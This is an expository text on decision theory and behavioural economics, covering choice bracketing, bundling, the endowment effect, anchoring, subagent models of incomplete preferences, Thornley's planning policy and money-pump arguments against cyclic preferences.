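Seventy-three per cent chose the sure gain and the risky loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. These choices were hypothetical. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in 2009, and 28% of participants still chose the worse combination.

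The period over which people evaluate a risk can also change their choice. In a 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, students could bet part of a fixed sum in each of nine rounds. They had a two in three chance of losing the bet and a one in three chance of winning two and a half times as much. Students who decided round by round bet about 50% of the money, while those who set their bets for three rounds at a time bet about 67%. A single bet loses two times in three, but three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. Someone who strongly dislikes losses will therefore find three bets more attractive than one. The experiment thus measures both the dislike of losses and narrow bracketing, the tendency to evaluate each bet separately. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* lists similar evidence about saving, investment and labour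 supply, and proposes a model to separate the two.

Broad bracketing can also change what people choose to consume. In 1990, Itamar Simonson let students choose snacks for three weekly classes. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, but only 9% did so when they chose each week. In *Diversification bias* (1995), Read and Loewenstein found the same pattern among children collecting sweets at Halloween. Every child who chose two bars at one house took one of each kind, but only 48% of those who chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses ended up with both kinds, although all the sweets went into the same bag. Read and Loewenstein attributed much of the effect to the framing itself, and much of the rest to people treating long intervals as if they were short. A student planning three snacks may imagine getting bored with her favourite, forgetting that she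 will have a week between snacks.

These experiments show that people don't fully combine their choices, but not whether they combine them partly. In *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024), Andrew Ellis and David Freeman tested for partial combining with choices about risky investments, sharing money and shopping. Between 40% and 43% of participants chose consistently with fully narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with fully broad bracketing. After adjusting for how easily each pattern could arise by chance, they classified 74% as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as somewhere in between.

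### Bundling

Ainslie thinks that people use broad bracketing to control their own impatience, by treating one choice as a decision about a whole series. This is often called bundling. Suppose that Hannah, with β = 0.75 and δ = 1, can have 8 units today or 10 tomorrow, and will face the same choice again tomorrow. Considered alone, today's choice favours the 8, since 0.75 × 10 is only 7.5. If she settles both choices together, she can compare four plans:

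| Today | Tomorrow | Value to her today |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 8 | Takes the 8 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Waits | Waits | 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 |
| Takes the 8 | Waits | 8 + 7.5 = 15.5 |
| Waits | Takes the 8 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 |

Suppose someone decides today between 8 today and 10 tomorrow, and also between 8 tomorrow and 10 the day after. If she multiplies the value of every future reward by β = 0.75, always waiting is worth 15 to her and never waiting is worth 14. Her bias favours only the 8 she could have today, because she discounts tomorrow's 8 just as she discounts the 10s. A more biased person, with β = 0.5, needs a series of five choices before always waiting is worth more than never waiting, by 25 to 24. Deciding on the whole series at once makes no difference to an exponential discounter with δ = 0.75, who prefers the 8 in every pair however far off it is.

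Hannah most prefers the third plan, which is to give in just this once and wait from tomorrow on. But tomorrow she will again value the immediate 8 at 8 and the delayed 10 at 7.5, so she can't count on waiting then. Ainslie argues that she treats today's choice as a precedent. If she watches films tonight, she will expect to watch them tomorrow too. Waiting today loses her 0.5 units, and waiting tomorrow is worth an extra 1.5 to her now, so she should wait today if doing so raises her chance of waiting tomorrow by more than about 33 percentage points.

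Watching films tonight has to raise that chance, though, and not merely reveal it. If Hannah is the kind of person who gives in, tonight's choice may be evidence of what she will do tomorrow without making tomorrow any worse. Ainslie's account works best if her confidence in her resolve depends on her record. Robert Nozick suggested that an act can also matter for what it symbolises. Someone who sees a second helping as standing for overeating in general may refuse it even though it will do her no harm.

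Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with students in 2001. The students chose larger, later rewards more often when they had to make a whole series of choices at once. Suggesting that their present choice would predict their later ones had a similar but smaller effect, as one would expect if people only partly believe that one choice sets a precedent.

### Which frame is closer to what she values

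The case for the wide frame is clearest when the narrow one hides something a person already cares about. Everyone who saw Tversky and Kahneman's gambles combined chose the better option, so it would be odd to say that people who chose the worse one when the gambles were presented separately valued having less money. Similarly, a smoker who treats the harm of each cigarette as zero will greatly underestimate the harm of a hundred thousand, and she can correct this error without changing what she values.

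When Hannah bundles a hundred evenings into one decision, ninety-nine of them are in the future, so her preference for immediate pleasure has almost no effect on the result. That result isn't evidence for or against the view that caring more about the present is a mistake. Someone who holds that view will say that the wide frame corrects her preference, while someone who thinks the preference is part of her values will say that the wide frame dilutes it.

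Wide frames also leave out options and information. A person who compares only "always" with "never" will miss the best option if it lies between them. In Elson's model, the self-torturer who refuses to touch the dial gives up the 32.3 units he could have had at setting 10. A policy also can't easily take account of how a person will feel on the day. In the earlier example of Hannah's tired and fresh evenings, always working was slightly better on average than always watching films. But if she correctly judges how she feels each night and decides accordingly, she gains another 0.8 units an evening, because films are better by 1 unit on the four evenings in five when she is tired. She could adopt a rule to work only when she is fresh, but if she is present-biased, she may tell herself she is tired when she is not.

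Small pleasures can seem negligible when people consider a long period, just as small harms can when they consider a single occasion. One evening of films will make no noticeable difference to how happy Hannah's life is, so on any given evening she might reasonably decide to work. If she reasons like this every evening, she will never take one off. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people increasingly regretted having chosen work over pleasure as time passed. Guilt about indulgence faded, while the feeling of having missed out grew. People looking back may forget what the work gained them, but their regrets are evidence against the assumption that a longer view always favours work.

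The width of the frame alone is a poor guide to what someone values. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin conclude that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions. If Hannah changes her choice because the wide frame helps her notice a drawback she had treated as negligible, her new choice is probably closer to what she values. If she plans three different snacks because she wrongly expects to tire of her favourite, the choices she would make week by week are the better guide.

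## Preferences that depend on the path taken

Hannah's preferences can also depend on what happened before she faced her options. If a colleague gives her a mug and then offers to swap it for chocolate, she may keep the mug, even though she might have kept the chocolate if he had given her that first. A preference between x and y is path-dependent when a person ranks x above y after one history but not after another, even though what each option would bring her from then on, and what she knows about it, are the same in both cases.

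Satiation, learning and habit don't count as path-dependent preferences, because they change the options or what Hannah knows about them. She enjoys a fourth slice of pizza less than the first, learns from a soggy mushroom pizza not to order another, and finds an evening at the piano more rewarding after a year of practice.

Whether Hannah's preferences count as path-dependent also depends on how finely we describe the options. If we replace "the mug" with "the mug that came first", her preferences will never depend on the path, because no two histories will offer her the same thing. The finer description is reasonable if she cares about the history, as she might if the mug came from her grandmother. If she sees no reason to care which object her colleague picked up first, it hides the path dependence.

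### Keeping what one has

In an experiment reported in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave mugs to 76 students in one class. They filled in a short questionnaire with the mugs in their possession, and he then offered each a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. They only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper to swap. Another 87 students received the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug, and 55 simply chose between the two.

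| What students received first | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Nothing | 56% | 44% |

If what students held made no difference, about 56% of every group should have preferred the mug. But only 11% of those given the mug traded it for the chocolate, and only 10% of those given the chocolate traded it for the mug. If the groups had similar tastes, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever object they received. Knetsch assigned the objects by class rather than randomly to each student, so differences between classes could have affected the results, but they would have to be enormous to explain them.

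Students who were almost indifferent might have kept what they had just to avoid deciding. Knetsch therefore ran a second experiment to measure how much having something changed its value to students. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price they would accept for them. He gave another 39 students $2 each and asked how many bars they would want in exchange. A random draw set the actual offer, so students did best by answering honestly. On average, students who had chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, while those who had money valued it at $0.90.

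Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, found that the effect persisted in markets where people could learn from experience. They gave mugs to a random half of the participants. The people who most wanted a mug were as likely to start without one as with one, so about half of the mugs should have been sold, but far fewer were. In one experiment, they also asked some people without a mug to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Sellers faced the same choice, since they too would go home with either a mug or money. But the median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser preferred the money once it reached $3.12.

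The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that ownership caused the asymmetry. A student who receives a mug may take this as a hint that the mug is the better gift, or may feel awkward returning a present in front of the class. In 2007, Plott and Zeiler repeated the exchange experiment with procedures designed to remove such influences, and the asymmetry disappeared. It returned when they used more traditional procedures again. If students were responding to a hint about quality, they had learned something, and their preferences were not path-dependent in the strict sense.

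Plott and Zeiler had earlier found that buying and selling prices for mugs no longer differed once people had training and practice. But in 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden found that the gap remained for lottery tickets under the same procedures, and in 2015 Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler failed to replicate the result for mugs.

Experience also matters, though probably experience of trading rather than age. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001) used Knetsch's method with children and undergraduates and found no sign that the effect weakened with age. But List (2003) found that dealers at a sports-card show swapped objects nearly half the time, as expected if ownership made no difference, while ordinary visitors swapped only about a quarter of the time.

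Alternatively, people may compare each option with what they expected to have, and dislike falling short of it. If so, someone who expects to lose her mug should be more willing to swap it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested this by varying the chance that the experimenter would force people to exchange, and its results contradict the prediction. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) varied only how likely people were to end up owning a mug or a pen. They also found little support for expectations alone producing the endowment effect.

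The 79% figure probably overstates how many people have path-dependent preferences, since some of Knetsch's students may have been reacting to how he made the offer. But misunderstanding can't easily explain the whole difference between sellers and choosers, so a weaker effect seems likely to be real.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

An irrelevant number can have a similar effect. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and said whether they would pay that much for each product. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

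The students knew where the digits came from, so the digits gave them no information about the keyboard. Yet their offers were orderly, with almost all of them offering more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that an accident sets the general level of a person's prices, and she then prices similar things sensibly relative to one another.

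One explanation is that Hannah has no exact price for a keyboard. She may be sure that it is worth more than $20 to her and less than $50, but have no preference between the keyboard and any amount in that range. If she has to name a price, the last number she saw may determine which one she picks. On this view, the arbitrary number affects her answer because she has no existing preference within the range, so it should matter less for things she has firm opinions about.

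Later experiments have often found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries in 2012. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List then repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. Arbitrary numbers can probably shift what people will pay, but a shift by a factor of three or more, as with the keyboard, seems exceptional.

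### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may also make a person like it more. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household products, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if they had originally liked the two about equally. Psychologists used this design for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the design could produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed.

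Suppose Hannah rates two posters 6 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise, and her true liking for each poster is equally likely to be 5 or 7. She takes the one she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. The poster she takes is a 7 unless both are 5s, so its average is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5. The average for the one she leaves is 5.5. If she then rates both posters again accurately, her ratings will differ by one point on average, although she likes each poster exactly as much as before, because her choice reflected differences in liking that her first ratings did not.

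To check for this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected either rating, but the items people later chose still rose between the two ratings relative to the ones they rejected.

Other researchers have since removed the problem by having people choose blindly. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. They actually saw meaningless symbols, so their choices couldn't reflect what they already liked. They still rated a destination higher after "choosing" it, but not when a computer had made the choice. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoid the flaw in Brehm's design and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So Brehm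 was right that choosing changes preferences, though his experiment didn't show it.

This path dependence differs from the kind seen in refusing to trade a mug. If Hannah now likes the poster more and will enjoy looking at it more, her new preference reflects a real difference in pleasure, even though her earlier choice created that difference.

### A committee with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a simple model of someone who keeps whatever she has. An agent might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuse the reverse. Wentworth treats this agent as a committee of two subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves neither subagent worse off.

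| Pizza | Value to the pepperoni lover | Value to the mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Both toppings | 3 | 3 |

The committee will swap plain cheese for any of the others, and will swap anything for both toppings. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni lover would fall from 2 to 1, and the mushroom lover blocks the reverse trade for the same reason. If it starts with plain cheese, it will therefore end up with pepperoni or mushroom, whichever someone offers first.

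No single utility function over pizzas can describe this. If pepperoni had higher utility, the committee would trade mushroom for it. If the utilities were equal, any improvement to the mushroom pizza would make it better than pepperoni. Now suppose extra mushrooms raise its values to 1.2 and 2.2. The committee would trade the old mushroom pizza for the new one, but it would not trade pepperoni for it, because the pepperoni lover would fall from 2 to 1.2. Kay's extra day of holiday illustrated the same test for incomplete preferences.

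A committee like this can represent any transitive strict preferences over a finite number of options, with or without gaps. It can have one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the person's existing preferences. If she prefers x to y, so do all the members. If she has no preference between them, some members rank x higher and others rank y higher, so the committee won't trade in either direction. Usually far fewer members are enough. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension, and for the four pizzas it is two.

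Vetoes can also reproduce Knetsch's chocolate prices. If one member values a bar at $0.90 and another at $1.83, the committee won't pay more than $0.90 for a bar it lacks or accept less than $1.83 for one it has. So a large difference between buying and selling prices might come from a gap in someone's preferences rather than from any special pain at losing things. The experiment with choosers gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains the difference. Someone who holds neither a mug nor the money has no default to keep, so the veto model doesn't predict which she will choose. The median chooser valued a mug at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that the median buyer would pay. That is easier to explain if owning a mug makes people value it more.

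Some path dependence has nothing to do with possessions. At eight o'clock, Hannah may prefer films if she has been on the sofa and the report if she has been at her desk. Wentworth handles such cases by adding the history to the description of her situation, so that "films after an hour on the sofa" and "films after an hour at the desk" are separate states. She can't trade one past for another, so she needs no preference between them. This makes the mathematics work but, like replacing "the mug" with "the mug that came first", it represents the effect of her history without showing whether she has any reason to care about it.

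### Whether the parts are real

Kaj Sotala has used subagents to explain why people don't do what they think they should. Suppose Hannah tells everyone that she ought to start her report, but every evening she doesn't. In Sotala's account, only some parts of her mind are convinced. Another part may expect the finished report to attract criticism, and she won't start while it objects. She delays because the parts disagree about whether starting is a good idea, not because she fails to act on a settled judgement. If he is right, she would do better to find out what the objection is than to try harder.

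In the veto model, Hannah never starts the report because a single objection is enough to keep her on the sofa. But if she is already at her desk, the part of her that wants the report finished should veto the move to the sofa, and yet people often abandon work they have begun. Sotala allows for this by giving vetoes only to parts that are strong enough at the time to block a decision. That is more realistic, but without an independent measure of strength, it could explain almost anything Hannah does.

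Treating the subagents as real also faces a more general objection. A committee can represent any transitive preferences with gaps, so finding one that represents Hannah's is no evidence about how her mind works. She might have a single decision process that follows the rule "keep what you have unless something else is clearly better". Many different committees would also predict the same trades, so even if she did have parts, we couldn't tell which ones from her choices.

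The word "subagents" also doesn't explain much unless we know how the subagents reach decisions. Hannah's three criteria for spending an evening could be three subagents, and her preferences were cyclic when she decided by majority vote. Wentworth's committee avoids cycles because it requires unanimity.

Wentworth answers that ruling out cycles is already a substantial restriction, and that evolution might favour minds that really are committees of subagents with vetoes, because a mutation that alters one subagent leaves another committee without cycles. In most other designs, a random change could easily introduce a cycle that wastes resources. This is a conjecture about what would be efficient, and the people in earlier experiments who seemed to have cyclic preferences are some evidence against assuming that minds work this way. To find out whether Hannah's reluctance comes from a separate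 part with its own goals, we would need evidence about the process, such as whether answering one particular worry is enough to get her writing.

### What gaps can cost

*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield 2013) points out that incomplete preferences are pervasive in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice. The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they lead people into dominated strategies.

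Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, illustrates the danger with the case of Abraham, who sets out at God's command to sacrifice Isaac on a mountain and turns back at its foot, having damaged his son's trust. If he has a gap between submitting to God and saving Isaac, each decision is reasonable when he makes it. With invented numbers for the two things he cares about, his options are these:

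| Outcome | Submission to God | Isaac's life and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 10 |
| Sets out, then turns back | 0 | 8 |
| Sacrifices Isaac | 10 | 0 |

Neither of his decisions goes against a preference, but together they give him 0 and 8 when he could have had 0 and 10.

A committee that vetoes every loss would have protected him by refusing to leave home, because leaving to sacrifice Isaac lowers the second number from 10 to 0. But this caution has its own drawback, which Wentworth and David Lorell describe in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had previously thought an agent could keep the gaps in its preferences without following a dominated strategy, but he now thinks he was wrong.

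Their example is about two friends, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a change.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first, John vetoes that trade and they keep the mushroom.

Now suppose that on half their evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They refuse every offer, so David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. Both would do better if they signed a contract in which each gives up one veto. They would then eat anchovy on half their evenings and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other half, which would raise David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

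If offers of pepperoni came three times as often as offers of anchovy, this contract would be bad for David, who would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. David gives up his veto with probability one third, while John gives up his for certain. They can then expect anchovy on three quarters of their evenings, as often as without a contract, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the rest.

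Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps in preferences tend to close. Whenever someone prefers B to A but can't compare either with C, she can gain by making a commitment that fills the gaps. Once she has nothing more to gain, a utility function describes her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several difficulties. For example, their argument assumes that David and John expect the same offers, and that the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade.

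### Refusing anything worse than what one turned down

That last assumption is the weak point, according to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He is interested in gaps because they might help people build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, but his argument applies to anyone. A person who looks ahead doesn't have to fill her gaps to avoid dominated strategies. She can compare whole plans and rule out any plan that another one beats. David and John have four plans in the original example, where the two kinds of offer are equally common:

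| Plan | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both offers | 2.5 | 2 |

They rule out refusing both offers because accepting both is better for each of them. None of the other three plans beats another, so they may follow any of the three. They avoid the dominated strategy without first agreeing on how anchovy compares with the other pizzas.

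Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know what offers are coming, but they can compare plans if they have some idea of the chances. Suppose David and John hold mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, with a 60% chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow. If they plan to accept both offers, David expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and John expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Both expect more than mushroom gives them, so they should make the swap. If the chance is 40%, John expects only 1.8, which is less than mushroom gives him, so neither plan is better for both of them. They may misjudge the chances and regret their decision, but the same could happen to someone whose preferences had no gaps.

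Thornley proposes that a person who has already started on a plan should never settle for an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, Abraham may not turn back once he has turned down staying at home.

This policy will not make Abraham act against his preferences, as long as they are transitive and stable and he foresaw his options. Suppose the policy rules out turning back because that is worse than staying at home, but he prefers turning back to the sacrifice. By transitivity, he also prefers staying at home to the sacrifice. Every outcome of setting out was then worse than staying at home, so he would never have left.

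*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises this idea. A person first finds the plans acceptable by her current preferences, then uses her history only to break ties, ruling out plans that were worse than another she could have followed earlier. The article proves that someone who plans ahead in this way will not follow a dominated strategy, even when she is uncertain what will happen. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict one.

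Breaking ties in this way makes choices depend on the past. Another man might wake at the foot of the mountain after someone has carried him there in his sleep. He has the same values as Abraham, and his son trusts him just as little. The two men now have the same options. But the second man has turned nothing down, so he may go home, while Abraham must go on and kill his son.

Abraham's case differs from that of someone who honours a sunk cost by sitting through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket. She would rather leave, while Abraham, by assumption, has no preference between going on and turning back. The policy was never meant to override a preference such as hers. A reader who is certain that Abraham should turn back probably doesn't accept that the two values are incomparable.

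Still, it is not clear what Abraham gains by going on. He can no longer stay at home, and the sacrifice is no better than turning back. The policy guarantees only that his decisions together won't leave him with something worse than he could have had. It is more useful when he is deciding whether to set out. If he isn't prepared to go through with the sacrifice, he should stay at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman gives much the same advice, based on the general value of planning. In his view, a rational person who faces incomparable options adopts a plan and sticks to it unless there is a problem with it.

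In less terrible cases, the policy often gives sensible advice. After Hannah turned down the cinema with her friends to write her report, it would have told her not to watch films alone, since she definitely prefers going to the cinema with them. But the policy works badly when preferences change. Suppose that at the foot of the mountain Abraham sees how frightened Isaac is and comes to prefer turning back over sacrificing him. Both options are now worse than staying at home, which he has already passed up, so Thornley's policy, taken literally, forbids both. If Abraham used history only to break ties, he would turn back, because there is no longer a tie.

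The policy is also demanding, since people would have to remember everything they have turned down. Keeping what they already have doesn't require this, and Abraham would have stayed at home if he had followed that rule. A habit like that of Knetsch's students might therefore be an easy way for someone with gaps in her preferences to avoid his mistake, but it would also leave her with mushroom pizza when she could have got a better one in two trades.

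Wentworth also worries that someone who uses her past choices to settle later ones will gradually come to act as if she had complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we shouldn't infer that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have picked the water. The article also shows that when new options appear unexpectedly, past choices can close some gaps but never all of them. A person following through on a single plan may therefore behave in a way that fits a utility function perfectly, even if she had no preference between that plan and several others when she chose it.

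## Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

Cycles in preferences are harder to defend than gaps, which a careful planner can have without ending up with something worse than she could have had. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave two arguments against cycles, both about a Mr. S who can be a full professor on $5,000 a year, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the higher rank.

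Davidson and colleagues first argue that a person chooses rationally only if they prefer no other option to the one they choose. Whichever job Mr. S takes, he prefers one of the others, so he can't choose rationally. They allow that he may have a good reason for each comparison, but they think his reasons could never be good enough to justify all three together.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz questions this argument. A preference between two jobs may show only what Mr. S would choose if only those two were on offer, and need not settle what he should choose from all three. When Hannah decided by a majority of three criteria, each of her options beat one rival and lost to the other, so she could reasonably treat them as equally good when all three were available. Rabinowicz calls a cycle like this benign, and calls a cycle vicious if it leaves no defensible choice from the full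 set. To show that benign cycles are irrational too, we need a case in which the person only ever chooses between two options at a time.

### The money pump

In the second argument, Mr. S has the assistant professorship, and a cynical department head offers to improve his position for a small payment.

| Offer | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $25 |
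| Second | Associate professorship | Full professorship | $50 |
| Third | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $75 |

The original story ends when the department head proposes the third swap. If Mr. S pays another $25, he will have the job he started with and $75 less. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to demonstrate this loss, and thinks they may only have wanted to show that Mr. S would regret any choice. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

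For the argument to work, Mr. S's preferences must stay the same throughout and the series of trades must be possible. Gustafsson also relies on four further claims:

1. If a person prefers one option to another, there is some cost, however small, that she would pay to get it.
2. At each offer, she should go by her preference between the outcomes she can still reach, whatever she gave up or turned down earlier.
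3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences would force a person to do something irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson limits the third claim to cases where a person pays an exploiter for what she already had, because ending up with less than one could have had is not enough to show that one's preferences are irrational. Suppose someone offers Hannah $1, then $2 in its place, then $3, and so on for ever, and she gets nothing if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more, but it is not irrational for her to prefer more money to less.

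The fourth claim extends the argument to people who will never meet such a department head. Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational should not depend on which offers she happens to receive. Similarly, someone who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 is mistaken even if she never has to multiply them. The argument does not imply that people with cyclic preferences will lose money, so it isn't undermined by the fact that they rarely do.

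### Seeing the trades coming

Mr. S may have paid only because he didn't know what the department head would offer next. In that case he lost money because the department head knew more than he did, and his loss is no evidence that he was irrational. A convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance.

The original one does not. Suppose Mr. S knows that the three offers will come in order and will end as soon as he refuses one. He can work backwards:

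- At the third offer, he would swap the full professorship for the assistant one.
- Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up as an assistant professor, $75 poorer. Refusing it means being an associate professor, $25 poorer. He would refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore means being an associate professor, $25 poorer. He prefers that to his present job, so he accepts.

He makes one trade, ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had, and stops.

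Rabinowicz once thought that foresight always protected people with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found a money pump that works even on those with foresight. The department head now makes exactly three offers, and if Mr. S refuses one, the next is the same. Mr. S will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because he will prefer the new job to the one he has and no more offers will follow. He can therefore see at the second offer that accepting will take him one step further round the cycle than refusing would, which he always prefers. The same is true of the first offer, so he accepts all three and ends up in his original job, $75 poorer. He could have kept that job without paying anything by refusing every time.

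This reasoning requires Mr. S to predict what he would do after refusing an offer that he should have accepted. If he had just acted irrationally, he might have little reason to trust himself to act rationally next time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) presents a pump designed to avoid this difficulty. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the person pays at the beginning. Suppose Mr. S is already a full professor, and the department head will make him up to three offers, stopping as soon as Mr. S accepts one.

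| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he expects to be |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $25 to end the offers | Full professor, $25 poorer | Associate professor |
| Become an associate professor | Associate professor | Assistant professor |
| Become an assistant professor | Assistant professor | Full professor |

In every row, he prefers what he gets by accepting. So he pays the $25, although he could have remained a full professor for free by refusing all three offers.

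Because accepting ends the series, he needs to trust his own rationality only for as long as he has acted rationally, and he never has to predict what he would do after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third offer without having made a mistake. He would then accept it, and he could have foreseen this at the second offer, so refusing the second offer was a mistake after all. The same reasoning shows that refusing the first offer is a mistake.

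Mr. S arguably does nothing wrong by paying. Given how he would respond to the later offers, he can't secure the full professorship for free, and $25 is a reasonable price for it. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible, but blames the preferences that made it necessary. Comparing Mr. S with Hannah supports this view. When she is present-biased, she pays to bind an evening self who will rank films above the report, whereas he pays to guard against a later self who has exactly the same preferences as he has now.

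These improved money pumps are less realistic than the original, because hardly anyone knows in advance every offer they will receive. Someone who loses money by going round a cycle will usually have been surprised by the offers, so her ignorance is partly to blame.

### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S could also escape by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute person looks at all the outcomes she could reach, picks one that is worth choosing from the whole set, and follows the plan that leads to it. This requires a benign cycle, since in a vicious one no outcome is worth choosing. At the third offer, Mr. S would normally prefer to become an assistant professor. McClennen holds that adopting the plan changes how Mr. S evaluates his options, so that he now prefers to stay where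 he is.

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice does not rescue cyclic preferences, however one understands it:

- If Mr. S keeps to his plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, he acts irrationally at that moment.
- If the plan changes his preferences, he escapes only by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument said he should do.
- If the plan makes him unable to accept later offers, he is no longer in the situation described, where he could accept them.
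- If he comes to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is hard to see why. His reason for adopting it was to avoid the $25 payment, and by the third offer that payment is no longer in question.

The last point also applies to memory. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that such arguments depend on very unrealistic assumptions. People remember what they used to have, and Mr. S might refuse the third swap in the original story because he remembers having the same job for free. Gustafsson would call this honouring a sunk cost. By the third swap, Mr. S can no longer have the job for free, and his only choice is between being a full professor and paying $25 more to be an assistant professor.

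The second and fourth of Gustafsson's objections are persuasive, but the first depends on a principle that many philosophers reject. Most of those who discuss the self-torturer think he should stop at some setting even though he prefers the next one. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks his preferences are reasonable, already accepts that people should sometimes act against their preference between the two options available. They can then say that Mr. S should do so too. Someone who thinks the self-torturer's preferences are mistaken can accept Gustafsson's first objection.

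Rabinowicz takes a third position, that resoluteness is a useful ability, which people have to different degrees and can train, but not a requirement of rationality. He also thinks that a person can be open to exploitation without being irrational, and compares such a person to a married couple with joint savings. Suppose the wife prefers a hotel to a cottage and a cottage to a campsite, while the husband prefers a campsite to a hotel. They have booked the cottage. For a fee each time, the wife swaps it for the hotel, the husband swaps the hotel for the campsite, and the wife swaps the campsite for the cottage. The couple has paid three fees to end up with the cottage again, but neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice.

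His other comparison is with beliefs. Suppose Hannah thinks there is a one in five chance that a clever salesman will talk her down to 50% confidence in some claim, and that the claim would still be 75% likely if he did. She makes two bets at prices she now considers fair:

- She pays $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if he persuades her.
- She pays $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if he doesn't persuade her.

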